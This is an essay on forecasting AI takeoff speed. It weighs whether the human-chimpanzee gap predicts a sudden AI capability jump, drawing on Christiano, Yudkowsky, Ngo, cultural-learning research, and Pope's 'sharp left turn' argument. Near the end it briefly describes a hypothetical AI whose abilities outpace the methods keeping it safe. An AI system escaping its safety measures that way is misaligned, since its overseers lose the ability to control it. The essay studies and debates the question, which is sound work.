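# Chimpanzees, Cultural Learning and AI Takeoff Speeds: A 2022 Argument and Daniel Kokotajlo's Forecasts

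## How the gap between chimpanzees and humans became an argument for fast AI takeoff

On 2 December 2022, NickGabs, a user of the forum LessWrong, published a short post titled "Takeoff speeds, the chimps analogy, and the Cultural Intelligence Hypothesis". NickGabs asked whether the large gap in ability between chimpanzees and humans is good evidence that AI will also leap ahead suddenly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, did not write the post. He has given his views on the subject in forecasts and interviews.

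The question belongs to an older debate about AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In a fast takeoff, this happens so quickly that weaker AI has not transformed the world first. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, defined slow takeoff more exactly in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this would be fast by ordinary standards. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, while Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), an account of the debate for outsiders, puts the world economy's present doubling time at about 25 years, or a little under 3% growth a year. Christiano thought slow takeoff was more likely, but he gave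 fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Much of the interest in takeoff speed is practical. Alexander explains that in a slow takeoff, people see the transformation coming, can test systems slightly below human level, and have time to involve governments. A fast takeoff gives little warning, so anyone who wants to make AI safe must develop the methods beforehand, without trial and error.

Progress can be very fast without being discontinuous. A discontinuity is a jump in ability well above the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with the breadth of human ability) measures such a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. Computer chess had one in 2007 worth a bit over five years. Jumps worth more than about ten years seem to be rare. AI Impacts' unfinished search had verified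 around five and found several other probable cases. World output, by contrast, fits a single accelerating curve over the last 10,000 years, although the Industrial Revolution looks like an explosion on that scale. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls such trends "continuous, but fast" and interprets Christiano as expecting one.

### Bigger brains and better designs

The human and chimpanzee lines split about seven million years ago. Human brains are now three to four times larger than chimpanzee brains, and humans can do things chimpanzees can't, such as build nuclear power stations. The chimp analogy is the argument that this gap is a reason to expect a sudden gain in AI ability. It has two versions, one about computing power and one about design, and the evidence bears on them quite differently.

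In the compute version of the argument, humans differ from their primate relatives mainly in brain size, so a brain a few times larger brought a vast gain in ability. If AI ability scales with computing power as primate ability did with brain size, a similar increase in computing power could have the same effect, and developers can make that increase very quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threefold increase takes about eight months and a fourfold increase about ten (growth by a factor of *k* takes ln *k* / ln 5 years). Across Epoch AI's 90% interval of four to six times a year, the fourfold increase takes between nine months and a year.

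Those figures may be somewhat too low. About a third of the growth has come from longer training runs, which Epoch AI calculates will reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If nothing replaced that third, a quadrupling would take about fifteen months. Brain size may also correspond better to model size than to training compute. A model four times larger, trained on four times as much data, needs sixteen times the compute, which would take nearly 21 months to reach at the current growth rate. Under any of these assumptions, the equivalent of the chimpanzee-to-human step would take less than two years.

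But the same trend also counts against the simplest form of the inference. Since 2020, frontier training compute has grown by a factor of roughly 10,000, which is between six and seven quadruplings. Epoch AI finds that its index of model capabilities rose in a straight line over the later part of that period. The index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024 for models that reason step by step before answering, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not. That is very fast progress and a marked change of pace, but no single quadrupling of compute stands out the way humans stand out among apes.

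A defender can reply that most quadruplings have little effect, but one had a large effect. As Alexander points out, the step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee also roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, and not much came of it. But the argument then gives no way to tell which multiplication of compute to worry about, and it depends on whatever was special about the last step, which may not have been size. AI Impacts also questions the timing. If extra hardware is a cheap way to get outsized gains, developers will have used it long before they get near human level, and a sudden gain would require the opportunity itself to appear suddenly.

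Alexander also applies the analogy to time instead of neurons. Seven million years is about 1.4% of the 500 million since the Cambrian, which he treats as the start of brain evolution. The same share of AI's history, counted from the mid-1950s, is about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably could not double world output, so going from there to human level in one year would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. He calls the comparison forced, which seems right, since nothing connects the timescale of brain evolution to that of AI research.

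The design version does not depend on this arithmetic. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known advocate of the fast-takeoff view, who wrote a live commentary on Christiano's essay in September 2021 and then debated him (transcript in Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Yudkowsky starts from the premise that natural selection adds a limited number of genes to a lineage. Chimpanzees have the genes they do because those genes worked well for chimpanzee tasks. Humans came from similar stock with a limited number of additions, selected for tasks like chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans. Yet they turned out to be capable of chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear engineering, which none of their ancestors had practised.

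A small change to something built for a narrow range of tasks can make it capable of a far wider range. In Yudkowsky's phrase, somewhere among the possible designs for minds "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side". He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but less than 10% of the human effect on the environment. If AI researchers find a comparable change, the last system without it could look unremarkable. The six or seven quadruplings since 2020 are not evidence against his view, because he can say that none of them included such a change.

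### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano's general case for slow takeoff is that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to make, so somebody makes it first, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely intelligent AI would change the world almost as much. Chimpanzees look like a counterexample, because they seem to be slightly worse humans but have had almost no effect on the world. Christiano responded to this objection, and Ngo (2020) quoted his response at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, naming it the changing selection pressures argument.

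A chimpanzee's reproductive success depends very little on making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at these things could therefore go unselected for millions of years. Natural selection also cannot favour a skill for its value to distant descendants. It acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know, while most of the benefit of human intelligence goes to groups. When circumstances change and such a skill starts to matter more for reproduction, selection favours it strongly. Progress may therefore have been smooth when measured by fitness, which selection was acting on all along, even though it looks like an explosion when measured by technological power.

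The last step in the argument is that AI developers select for usefulness from the beginning. Christiano therefore expects steady progress in usefulness, and the chimpanzee case is little evidence about it because evolution was selecting for something else. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs better products for years but forgets to have a sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that cared about profit all along would never have had such a jump.

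Christiano added that the prior probability of his story limits how much we can learn about intelligence from the chimpanzee evidence. One way to spell this out is to let *q* be the probability, before looking at apes, that evolution would leave easy gains of this kind unused until late. If it would, we should expect a large gap between humans and chimpanzees even in a world where intelligence improves smoothly under direct selection. The gap then has a probability of at least *q* in the smooth world and at most 1 in the lumpy one, so seeing it can multiply the odds of lumpiness by at most 1/*q*. If *q* is one half, the odds can at most double, but if *q* is one twentieth, they could rise twentyfold, which would make the analogy strong evidence.

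Yudkowsky objected to this number. He replied that theories that explain away the few awkward data points one has often don't deserve a high prior, and he thought Christiano relied far too heavily on this one. His larger complaint was that the essay assumes smooth progress when it should derive it. In his reading, Christiano dismisses the evolutionary precedent because AI developers will act differently from evolution, then treats smooth progress as the default, which Yudkowsky called an argument from ignorance. He wanted a curve relating investment in cognition to results, fitted to the human case and then adapted for AI, which the essay doesn't provide.

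Yudkowsky agreed that evolution had not selected chimpanzees or humans for generality, so the path should look at least somewhat different when people aim for it on purpose. But he denied that this path must be smooth, because gradual changes in a design can have abrupt effects. No cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas handled 10% of its transactions a year earlier. The reaction in a nuclear pile dies away when the neutron multiplication factor is 0.999 and grows without limit when it is 1.001. Yudkowsky also doubted that the effects of a powerful AI would show up in world output in time, because regulation and slow adoption hold back the economic use of good technology. He expected ordinary growth until the end.

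I think each of them is right about the other's weak point, if one grants what each is trying to prove.

Christiano's argument weakens one piece of evidence for sudden progress, but it is not itself evidence that progress will be smooth. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as AI Impacts' finding that large jumps are rare in other technologies. Yudkowsky's argument shows that a small change with enormous effects exists somewhere among possible minds, but not that AI developers will reach it late and all at once, with no widely useful systems before it. Alexander, who set out both sides at length, was persuaded that the chimpanzee case should not be given much weight.

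### Ngo's two questions

A year before that exchange, the AI researcher Richard Ngo tried to assign probabilities to Christiano's argument. He asked whether there are simple changes to chimpanzees, or other animals, that would make them much better at accumulating culture, and whether humans will continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes to their AIs. He gave a 50% chance that the answer to the first question is yes and a 30% chance for the second, but warned that both questions were very hard to make precise.

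Ngo chose culture because so much intellectual work consists of absorbing and extending what other people know. The cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that humans surpass other apes mainly through skills for learning from others, starts from the same idea. Ngo judged that chimpanzees have fairly good general cognition and social skills but lack the cultural skills of language, imitation and teaching. He weighed three explanations. Advanced cultural skills might be of little use to an animal without near-human abilities in other respects (40%), selection might not have favoured them directly even though they would have been useful (45%), or they might be too complex for such an animal to acquire (15%).

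Only the 45% explanation fits Christiano's argument well. Language is no use to a lone speaker, and listeners have to worry about deception, so individual selection could easily fail to favour a skill that would benefit the group. Ngo was still uneasy about this explanation, because altruistic behaviour faces similar obstacles and has evolved in many animals, perhaps by starting among kin.

He drew on work by Lewis and Laland on how faithfully learners copy to support the view that culture is useless until other abilities are in place. Suppose a skill passes from one learner to the next, each copies it correctly with probability *p*, and the chain ends at the first failure. The expected number of people who hold the skill, counting the inventor, is 1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1/(1−*p*). That number is 10 at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Because small gains in accuracy can make a skill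 last much longer, a species whose memory and attention improve steadily could find culture becoming valuable rather abruptly. If so, the abrupt change comes from the usefulness of culture itself, and better-aimed selection would not remove it.

A commenter on Ngo's post objected that skills differ in difficulty. Catching a fish, for example, is easier to teach than building a house. Each skill may therefore have its own abrupt threshold, while the total number of skills above threshold, which is what matters, rises gradually. Ngo accepted the point but thought that accuracy matters more when skills build on one another. Arithmetic partly supports him. If a technique has ten steps, each copied independently, a learner gets all ten right 35% of the time at 90% accuracy per step and 60% of the time at 95%.

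On the second question, Ngo doubted that researchers are much less prone to oversights than evolution. The field neglected neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons*, and he suspected that nobody watching chimpanzees, with no example of cultural learning to go on, would have predicted what it could do. Computing power keeps growing while researchers overlook an idea, so they may have far more hardware to apply it with when they find it. He also raised a problem he called capabilities misspecification, in which developers want useful AI but can train only for what they can measure, and hope the resulting skills carry over. Such training could miss important abilities for much the same reason evolution did. In a footnote, he gave a consideration on the other side, that people can fill in for whatever an AI lacks, so a system with lopsided abilities can still be useful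 where an animal with them would die.

Ngo called Christiano's argument "a plausible consideration, but far from fully convincing", and he moved only slightly towards very fast takeoff. One commenter, whose name the GreaterWrong copy of the discussion does not show, asked why he had moved so little. If Christiano's argument requires a yes to both questions, it holds with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which leaves an 85% chance that it fails. Ngo answered that his post was a rebuttal of a rebuttal of one piece of support for the original claim, and that something so far removed has little effect on that claim. The multiplication also assumes that the two answers are independent, but Ngo said elsewhere in the thread that the questions are closely linked. Without that assumption, probabilities of 50% and 30% show only that the argument's chance of failing is between 70% and 100%.

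The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to the questions themselves. He wrote that there were obviously simple changes that made chimpanzee-like animals better at culture, or humans would not have evolved. He also thought it mattered little whether humans are cleverer optimisers than evolution, because evolution was not selecting for culture at all, whereas people building AI will select for intelligence and usefulness. In his view, even developers as "dumb" as evolution would produce continuous progress in usefulness if they kept judging their systems by it. He used himself as an example. A physics student who switches to abstract algebra will learn it quickly, and a graph of his algebra ability will show a sharp jump, but it would be odd to call his not learning algebra earlier an oversight, since he was trying to learn physics.

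Ngo thought this was largely a difference of framing, because culture is eventually very good for fitness, and so one can equally say that evolution pursued fitness badly. Shah asked whether a monkey with a mutation for a little proto-culture would have more children. If it would not, selection would not favor the mutation, however much the monkey's distant descendants might gain from it.

Shah's reply undermines most of the case for the 85% figure. The 30% in that calculation concerns whether developers will keep finding every simple improvement, but Christiano's argument requires only that they keep selecting for the right thing. Capabilities misspecification remains an objection because developers might not do that. To test the rest more cleanly, Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which monkeys are bred for progress towards a technological civilisation, and asked whether they would get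 there more smoothly than humans did. Shah expected that they would, at least if the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards a path about as abrupt as the human one.

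## The evidence that cultural learning explains human intelligence

Ngo and Shah disagreed about how human culture arose, but both treated it as central to what humans can do. The cultural intelligence hypothesis offers a reason, though people who cite it often merge two claims. The first is that young humans exceed apes mainly in skills for dealing with other people, such as learning by watching. The psychologists Esther Herrmann and Michael Tomasello tested this with three colleagues in 2007. The second is that human abilities come mostly from know-how built up over many generations and learned from others, and much less from raw individual intelligence. Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, argued for this in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015).

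Either claim could be true without the other. For example, humans might depend heavily on accumulated know-how because they are better at every kind of learning, not social learning in particular.

### The 2007 experiment

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year and were years away from starting school. The chimpanzees were between 3 and 21 years old and lived in African sanctuaries, and the orangutans lived in a care centre in Indonesia. The tasks took each participant three to five hours in total, spread over several days.

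Ten tasks concerned the physical world and included tracking a reward as its hiding place moved, choosing the larger of two quantities, and inferring from a noise where food was hidden. The six social tasks included copying a demonstrated solution, following someone's gaze, and working out what a person had tried and failed to do.

Under the rival general intelligence hypothesis, a larger brain improves memory, learning and inference in all domains. If that explained the human advantage, the children should have led by a similar margin on the physical and social tasks. The cultural hypothesis predicts a tie on the physical tasks and a clear lead on the social ones, which matches the average scores.

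| Trials answered correctly | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The result looks less clear-cut when broken down by task. The social average weights three scales equally, but one of them, social learning, consists of a single task with three trials. Without that task, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 points to 20. On one of the remaining tasks, gesturing to get a hidden reward, all three species did about equally well.

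The tie between chimpanzees and children on the physical tests also depends on one task. When given a single chance to rake in a reward with a stick, 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23% of the children. On the other three causality tasks, the children led by an average of 16 points, about the same as their lead in communication. Herrmann and colleagues noticed this and allowed that the distinctively human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's mental states as a special case. That would be an advantage in reasoning, even if it first evolved for understanding people, as they suggested.

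The physical tasks also seem unlikely to detect large differences in general ability. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons got results largely comparable to those of apes on the same tests. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar results for ravens on an adapted version. If the tests barely distinguish macaques from chimpanzees, which have roughly four times as many neurons, a tie between toddlers and chimpanzees is weak evidence that the larger human brain adds nothing to general ability.

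### Were the apes and children comparable?

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) object in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* that the groups compared in studies of this kind differ in much more than species. In the 2007 experiment, they say, the apes and children also differed in testing environment, relevant experience, recruitment, procedure and age. Children grow up with people who point at things, show them objects and play give-and-take, while most captive apes have had little of this. Such an upbringing should help with social tasks set by a human experimenter but do little for judging quantities of food, so it could produce the same pattern that the cultural hypothesis predicts.

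In an earlier experiment by Tomasello and colleagues, children were better on average than apes at using a pointing gesture to find a hidden object. But Leavens and colleagues report that two of the apes, an orangutan named Chantek and a chimpanzee named Erika, who had grown up in human surroundings, performed about as well as the children. Two animals are a very small sample, but a later study of 48 apes also suggests that upbringing matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other* lists rearing and social group among the strong predictors of an ape's performance.

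Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. Their apes had grown up in close contact with the humans who fed them, and were bolder than the children around new people and objects. Boldness did not correlate with scores on the social tasks, so fear of the experimenter probably doesn't explain the apes' low scores, though lack of practice still might.

The age difference weakens the case for cultural learning. The chimpanzees in the experiment were ten years old on average, four times as old as the children, yet the children already matched them on the physical tasks. Perhaps children will far outperform chimpanzees at everything as adults. Testing older children wouldn't settle this, because they would have had years of language and schooling, and nobody could tell how much of their lead came from that.

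These objections weaken the claim about children's inborn social skills more than they weaken Henrich's claim about know-how. If apes raised among people learn to understand pointing as well as toddlers do, upbringing matters more than the 2007 paper suggested. But no home-reared ape has mastered human technology or mathematics, so upbringing can't explain the whole difference between apes and humans.

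### A general factor in apes

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency with a single statistical factor called *g*. If apes have such a factor too, it is more plausible that general intelligence is what increased in humans.

*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) describes the evidence for a general factor of intelligence, *g*, as mixed. When Herrmann's group reanalysed its own data, it found two separate factors in chimpanzees and three in children, with no *g* in either. Another team gave 99 chimpanzees 13 tasks from a modified version of the same battery and did find a general factor. Genetic differences accounted for about 53% of its variation, and the results held when the team retested most of the animals two years later. The newest evidence, from *Individual Differences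 in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* (Bohn, Völter and colleagues, 2026), falls between these findings. The study followed 48 apes of four species for a year and a half. Scores on non-social tasks correlated substantially with one another, but scores on social tasks didn't correlate with each other or with anything else.

So apes may well have something like a general ability for non-social problems. But *g* describes how individuals of one species differ, and the question here is why two species differ. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) similarly argue in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* that *g* is a statistical abstraction from which one can't infer how cognition evolved.

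Michael Woodley of Menie and colleagues tried to connect the two questions in a commentary published with the review by Burkart and colleagues. They reported that children beat chimpanzees by more on the tasks most closely tied to *g*, which would make the 2007 data evidence for general intelligence. But the correlation came close to 1 only after they limited the comparison to the three tasks on which children varied most. With three data points, two unrelated, normally distributed quantities will correlate above 0.95 about one time in ten. The finding is weak evidence as it stands, but it deserves a follow-up with many more tasks.

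### Henrich's account of accumulated know-how

Henrich's evidence comes mostly from adults, and he discussed much of it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*. European explorers stranded in unfamiliar country regularly starved where foragers had thrived for thousands of years. The explorers had ordinary human brains, modern equipment for their time and every reason to think hard about food, but they lacked local knowledge of how to hunt and prepare it.

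That is good evidence that human reasoning is not enough without know-how. But the foragers also had human brains, so it is not evidence that know-how would be enough on its own.

Cassava processing shows how people can acquire knowledge that nobody worked out. Bitter cassava contains cyanide. Rinsing it improves the taste and makes it seem safe, but the poison still builds up in the body over time. South American peoples developed a long procedure that removes the danger. Henrich suggests that some households happened to process their cassava more thoroughly, stayed healthier and had more children. Their neighbours copied many of these successful families' habits, including the recipe, and nobody had to understand why it worked. When cassava reached Africa without the full procedure, people processed it badly and fell ill.

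The same goes for tools. When researchers asked Hadza bow makers in Tanzania about their bows, they understood some of the mechanics but could not say what would happen with a different wood, because they had never tried one.

Whiten (2017), in *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?*, points out that social learning may reduce how much an individual relies on its own cognition and exploration. Children will even copy steps that visibly do nothing, which other apes apparently don't do. A child who skipped every step that looked pointless would be reasoning better, but would end up eating less safely prepared cassava. Whiten's point supports Henrich's argument, because it shows how people could become very capable without reasoning much better. But it is a problem for the further idea, which Burkart and colleagues favour, that cultural learning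 also leads to greater general intelligence.

Henrich uses the term "collective brain" for the idea that how much know-how a population can hold depends on its size and on contact between its members. More people produce more ideas and more lucky mistakes, and contact spreads them. Henrich's example of contact failing is the Dorset people of the Arctic, who spread out, drifted apart in language, lost touch with one another and began to lose technology. The Inuit, who arrived with bows, sleds and whaling boats, replaced them. Henrich also applies the idea to Neanderthals. They had larger brains than the modern humans who replaced them, but ancient DNA suggests that Neanderthals lived in very small groups. This case is only suggestive, since Henrich says that nobody knows exactly what gave modern humans their advantage.

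### The start-up problem

Henrich argues that a start-up problem explains why only one surviving lineage depends on accumulated culture, even though it is so useful. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and a species can use more of it either for solving problems alone or for learning from others. Learning from others is worth that energy only if they know something useful, and they know little until individuals are already learning from one another.

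Suppose an animal can work out an amount *I* of useful knowledge alone, or copy a fraction *f* of what a companion knows. Before any culture exists, the companion also knows only *I*, so the copier gets *fI*, which is less than *I* if copying is imperfect. Selection will then favour working alone unless copying takes much less effort. In a large group, though, the copier can choose the most knowledgeable member, who knows *K*. Copying is better once *fK* is greater than *I*, which is more likely when copying is more accurate or the group is larger.

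Henrich thinks large groups were one of the conditions that got human ancestors past the obstacle two or three million years ago. These ancestors may have lived on the savanna, where predators would have pushed them into groups of perhaps a few hundred, though he says nobody is sure of the number. The climate was also fluctuating more. Cultural learning is only worthwhile if the environment changes slowly enough that the previous generation's knowledge is still useful, but too fast for genetic evolution to keep up. These ancestors also already had large brains for primates and hands that could use tools.

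This is a reconstruction, and one could probably tell a similar story about other conditions, but a formal model supports part of it. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, by a group including Muthukrishna, Doebeli and Henrich, simulates populations in which brain size, group size and ways of learning evolve together. In the simulations, heavy reliance on social learning required accurate copying and access to a range of people to copy from. A runaway increase in both brain size and knowledge happened only under narrow conditions.

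### Culture in other animals

In two experiments published in 2024, bumblebees and chimpanzees learned from others a behaviour too complex for them to invent individually, Scientific American reported. These results make it hard to maintain that only humans learn from each other things they could not invent alone. The primatologist Kathelijne Koops, who took no part in either study, said that the results challenge the idea of a fundamental distinction between humans and other animals. The experiments show that the capacity to receive such knowledge is widespread, but they don't establish whether a group of bees or chimpanzees would build it up unaided.

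There is now some evidence that chimpanzees have cumulative culture. *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues, 2024) combined genetic data with records of the tools that chimpanzees use at different sites. Genetic markers indicated that migrating females had once linked sites with complex sets of tools to sites with simpler versions, so the complex sets probably grew by additions to the simple ones. Andrea Migliano, one of the researchers, described this in a University of Zurich announcement as cumulative culture "at an early stage of development".

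Chimpanzees also learn more from one another than earlier surveys suggested. In *Chimpanzee culture beyond the conspicuous*, Slania, Gómez-Muñoz and colleagues (2025) studied social learning directly in wild chimpanzees. According to the Max Planck Society's *Overlooked breadth of chimpanzee culture*, they identified dozens of cultural behaviours that researchers had overlooked, including many everyday behaviours essential for survival.

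These studies reduce the apparent difference in kind between chimpanzee and human culture far more than the difference in amount. Gunasekaram's team traces cumulative culture back to the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. If that is right, chimpanzees have had it for some six or seven million years and have developed only a few multi-part toolsets. That fits Henrich's account rather well, because we would expect a species that has not overcome the start-up problem to have a little culture, and contact between groups seems to matter for chimpanzees too. It fits less well with any version of the hypothesis in which only humans have the necessary skills.

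Intelligent animals without culture raise a different difficulty for the cultural explanation. In *The evolution of general intelligence in all animals and machines*, Holekamp and Miikkulainen (2017) argue that a good theory should explain general intelligence in every species that has it. Octopuses are mostly solitary and die young, yet they explore, play, use tools and recognise individual humans. Holekamp and Miikkulainen prefer the view that unpredictable environments select for flexible intelligence directly.

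Whiten partly answers the octopus problem by noting that two hypotheses share one name. Tomasello's is about what sets humans apart, while the other, developed by Carel van Schaik and others, is about the intelligence of great apes and perhaps other animals. Octopuses are a problem only for the second. A letter in Inference (2021) says that the model by Muthukrishna and colleagues predicts two paths to a large brain, one through social learning and one through solitary trial and error. Octopuses would be on the solitary path, though nobody had yet tested this prediction on them. But if large brains can evolve without culture, a large brain is not in itself a sign that culture produced it.

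### Why the brain tripled

If cultural learning explains most of human intelligence, it is unclear why humans needed a brain three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Whiten's point that copying takes less effort than working things out makes this more puzzling. In the model in the Inference letter, a species that switches from solitary to social learning may even evolve a smaller brain, because it can get the same knowledge with less brain tissue.

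Muthukrishna and colleagues answer that the amount of knowledge grows. Once a population has accumulated a lot of useful know-how, individuals with more room to store and manage it survive better. Larger brains then let the population accumulate still more, which makes a further increase in brain size worthwhile. On their account, this feedback between culture and brain size drove the tripling, and it continues until something else stops it, such as the difficulty of giving birth to babies with larger heads.

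That explanation is coherent, but the model can't show that the extra brain tissue was used for storage instead of better reasoning. It treats brain size, complexity and organisation as a single quantity, and increasing that quantity improves both solitary and social learning. Even if brains grew because culture made larger ones worth having, they could also have become better at reasoning.

The dates are also a problem. Henrich puts the start of the process two or three million years ago. Herrmann and colleagues think that the crucial social skills had probably not yet appeared in *Homo erectus*, one to two million years ago. This is partly because its brain still grew in a pattern closer to a chimpanzee's, and partly because there are few signs of elaborate cultural differences between its groups. If they are right, those skills can't explain any expansion of the brain that came before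 them. Simpler forms of social learning could explain it, and so could selection for general intelligence.

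## The 2022 argument that the chimpanzee case says little about AI

NickGabs accepts that humans are vastly more capable than chimpanzees despite fairly similar brains, but denies that this tells us much about AI. The post is short and informal. Set out in order, its argument has five steps:

1. Skills for learning from other people, above all language and imitation, explain most of the human advantage over chimpanzees.
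2. In human ancestors, these skills and the stock of culture both started near zero. Each made the other more worth having, and together they produced the jump.
3. Language models have had a huge stock of human text from the start, so training has pressed them to make use of it all along.
4. That stock will stay roughly constant until AIs contribute significantly to the growth of knowledge.
5. AI development therefore lacks what made the human jump sudden, and the jump should not recur.

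NickGabs concludes that the chimpanzee case is only weak evidence for fast takeoff. The argument is not evidence for slow takeoff. Anyone who expected a fast takeoff because of the chimpanzee case should become less confident, but NickGabs allows that there may be other reasons to expect one.

The post gives four reasons for the first step. Apes do far worse than small children only on cultural skills, as in the experiment by Herrmann and colleagues, and feral children are not known for impressive thinking. Language was the largest behavioural difference between early humans and other animals. Humans gained most of their power over the world recently, through farming, metalworking and science. Finally, psychologists seem to favour the cultural explanation. The post doesn't mention Henrich, although his evidence about stranded explorers and cassava is stronger than most of these reasons.

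Feral children are especially poor evidence. The example discussed under *How Smart Are Humans?*, a post with a similar argument, is Genie, a girl who spent her first 13 years in isolation. She also suffered severe abuse, so nobody can tell how much of her impairment came from the lack of language.

The rest of the argument depends more on how recently humans became powerful. If people with modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years without transforming the world, then transforming it also required the culture that later generations accumulated.

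The second and third steps apply the start-up problem to machines. Copying beats learning alone only if the fraction *f* that a copier picks up exceeds *I*/*K*, where *I* is what an individual can work out alone and *K* is what the best-informed companion knows. If *K* is only a tenth larger than *I*, copying is worthwhile only above 91% accuracy. If *K* is a thousand times *I*, which seems a modest guess for the internet, anything above 0.1% is enough. A language model therefore benefits from even very poor cultural skills, and from each small improvement in them.

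NickGabs gives no equations for the fourth step, but a toy model makes its role clearer. In the model, skill at using culture grows at a rate proportional to the stock of culture, and the stock grows at a rate proportional to skill, so both grow exponentially. If the stock is fixed, skill grows only linearly. The model is much too simple for forecasting, but it illustrates why the argument applies only until AIs add substantially to knowledge, at which point the feedback returns.

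NickGabs presents this as a specific version of Christiano's argument about changing selection pressures, in which the pressure that changed was selection for language and cultural learning.

### Could the ability to use culture arrive suddenly?

NickGabs allowed for one exception, in which language models have access to most human knowledge but cannot use it properly until some improvement lets them do so all at once. NickGabs thought this unlikely because models had been improving steadily and gradual progress is a sensible default assumption.

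Matthew Barnett had made a similar case in an earlier LessWrong post about whether humans are really the most intelligent animals. He distinguished raw innovative ability, meaning what someone could work out from scratch, from the ability to process culture. He argued that if human dominance comes from culture, a sudden jump in AI is less likely, because AI had already crossed the only sharp line he could see, between not processing culture at all and processing it badly. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could already process culture to some extent.

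One commenter suggested another threshold. Some people, the commenter wrote, never learn to build mental models of the world and reason from them in new ways. Others do, and keep correcting those models, so copies of them running for millennia would get staggeringly further. The evidence for this is anecdotal, and variation among people doesn't show how quickly AI training would cross such a threshold. But smooth progress below a threshold doesn't show that the threshold isn't there.

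Another reply to Barnett argued that slow changes in a species' intelligence can cause fast changes in its capability, even if the improvement is in raw innovation, because innovations make further innovation easier. A species might learn well enough to preserve its inventions for generations, yet invent too little to start this feedback. If its inventiveness then rises slowly, inventions accumulate until they speed up further invention, and capability then grows quickly with no further change in the brain. The commenter added that explaining the change by culture doesn't remove the puzzle, since cultural learning went from a minor advantage to total dominance very quickly by evolutionary standards.

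NickGabs's second step answers that last point, because feedback between skills and culture can produce a sudden rise without a sudden change in either. But the commenter's explanation also relies on feedback, and it doesn't require the cultural intelligence hypothesis. This makes the first step less important than it looks. Even if humans are much better reasoners than chimpanzees, their rise could still have come from a feedback process that started near zero, and we would still need to know whether a similar process could start in AI.

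### The bottleneck in human evolution

Four months after NickGabs, Pope (2023) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities suddenly spread across many fields while the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect one often cite human evolution as evidence.

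Pope's explanation of the human case starts with how much learning is lost at death. An animal learns throughout its life but passes on only its genes. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. If culture then saves just one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, knowledge will accumulate about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. This figure is very rough because nobody knows how to equate a brain's update with a generation of natural selection, but the argument could still hold if the figure were off by a factor of a thousand.

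In this account, brains had been improving smoothly, and the sudden change came when culture preserved learning that had been lost each time an individual died. AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run, whereas evolution produced vast numbers of small learners. Developers do train new models from scratch, but each model uses much more compute than the last. If every run uses *k* times as much as the one before, all the earlier runs together used 1/(*k*−1) as much compute as the current one. With *k* at 5, reusing all of that earlier compute perfectly would add only 25% to the current run's compute.

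Pope's argument assumes less than NickGabs's. It can hold whether or not toddlers reason better than chimpanzees, as long as culture caused the sudden part of the human rise. But Pope draws too sharp a contrast between humans and other animals. Chimpanzees learn a good deal from one another and may have had cumulative culture for millions of years, so humans went from keeping a little knowledge to keeping far more. That still allows for an enormous speed-up, but Pope doesn't explain why humans became so much better at keeping knowledge.

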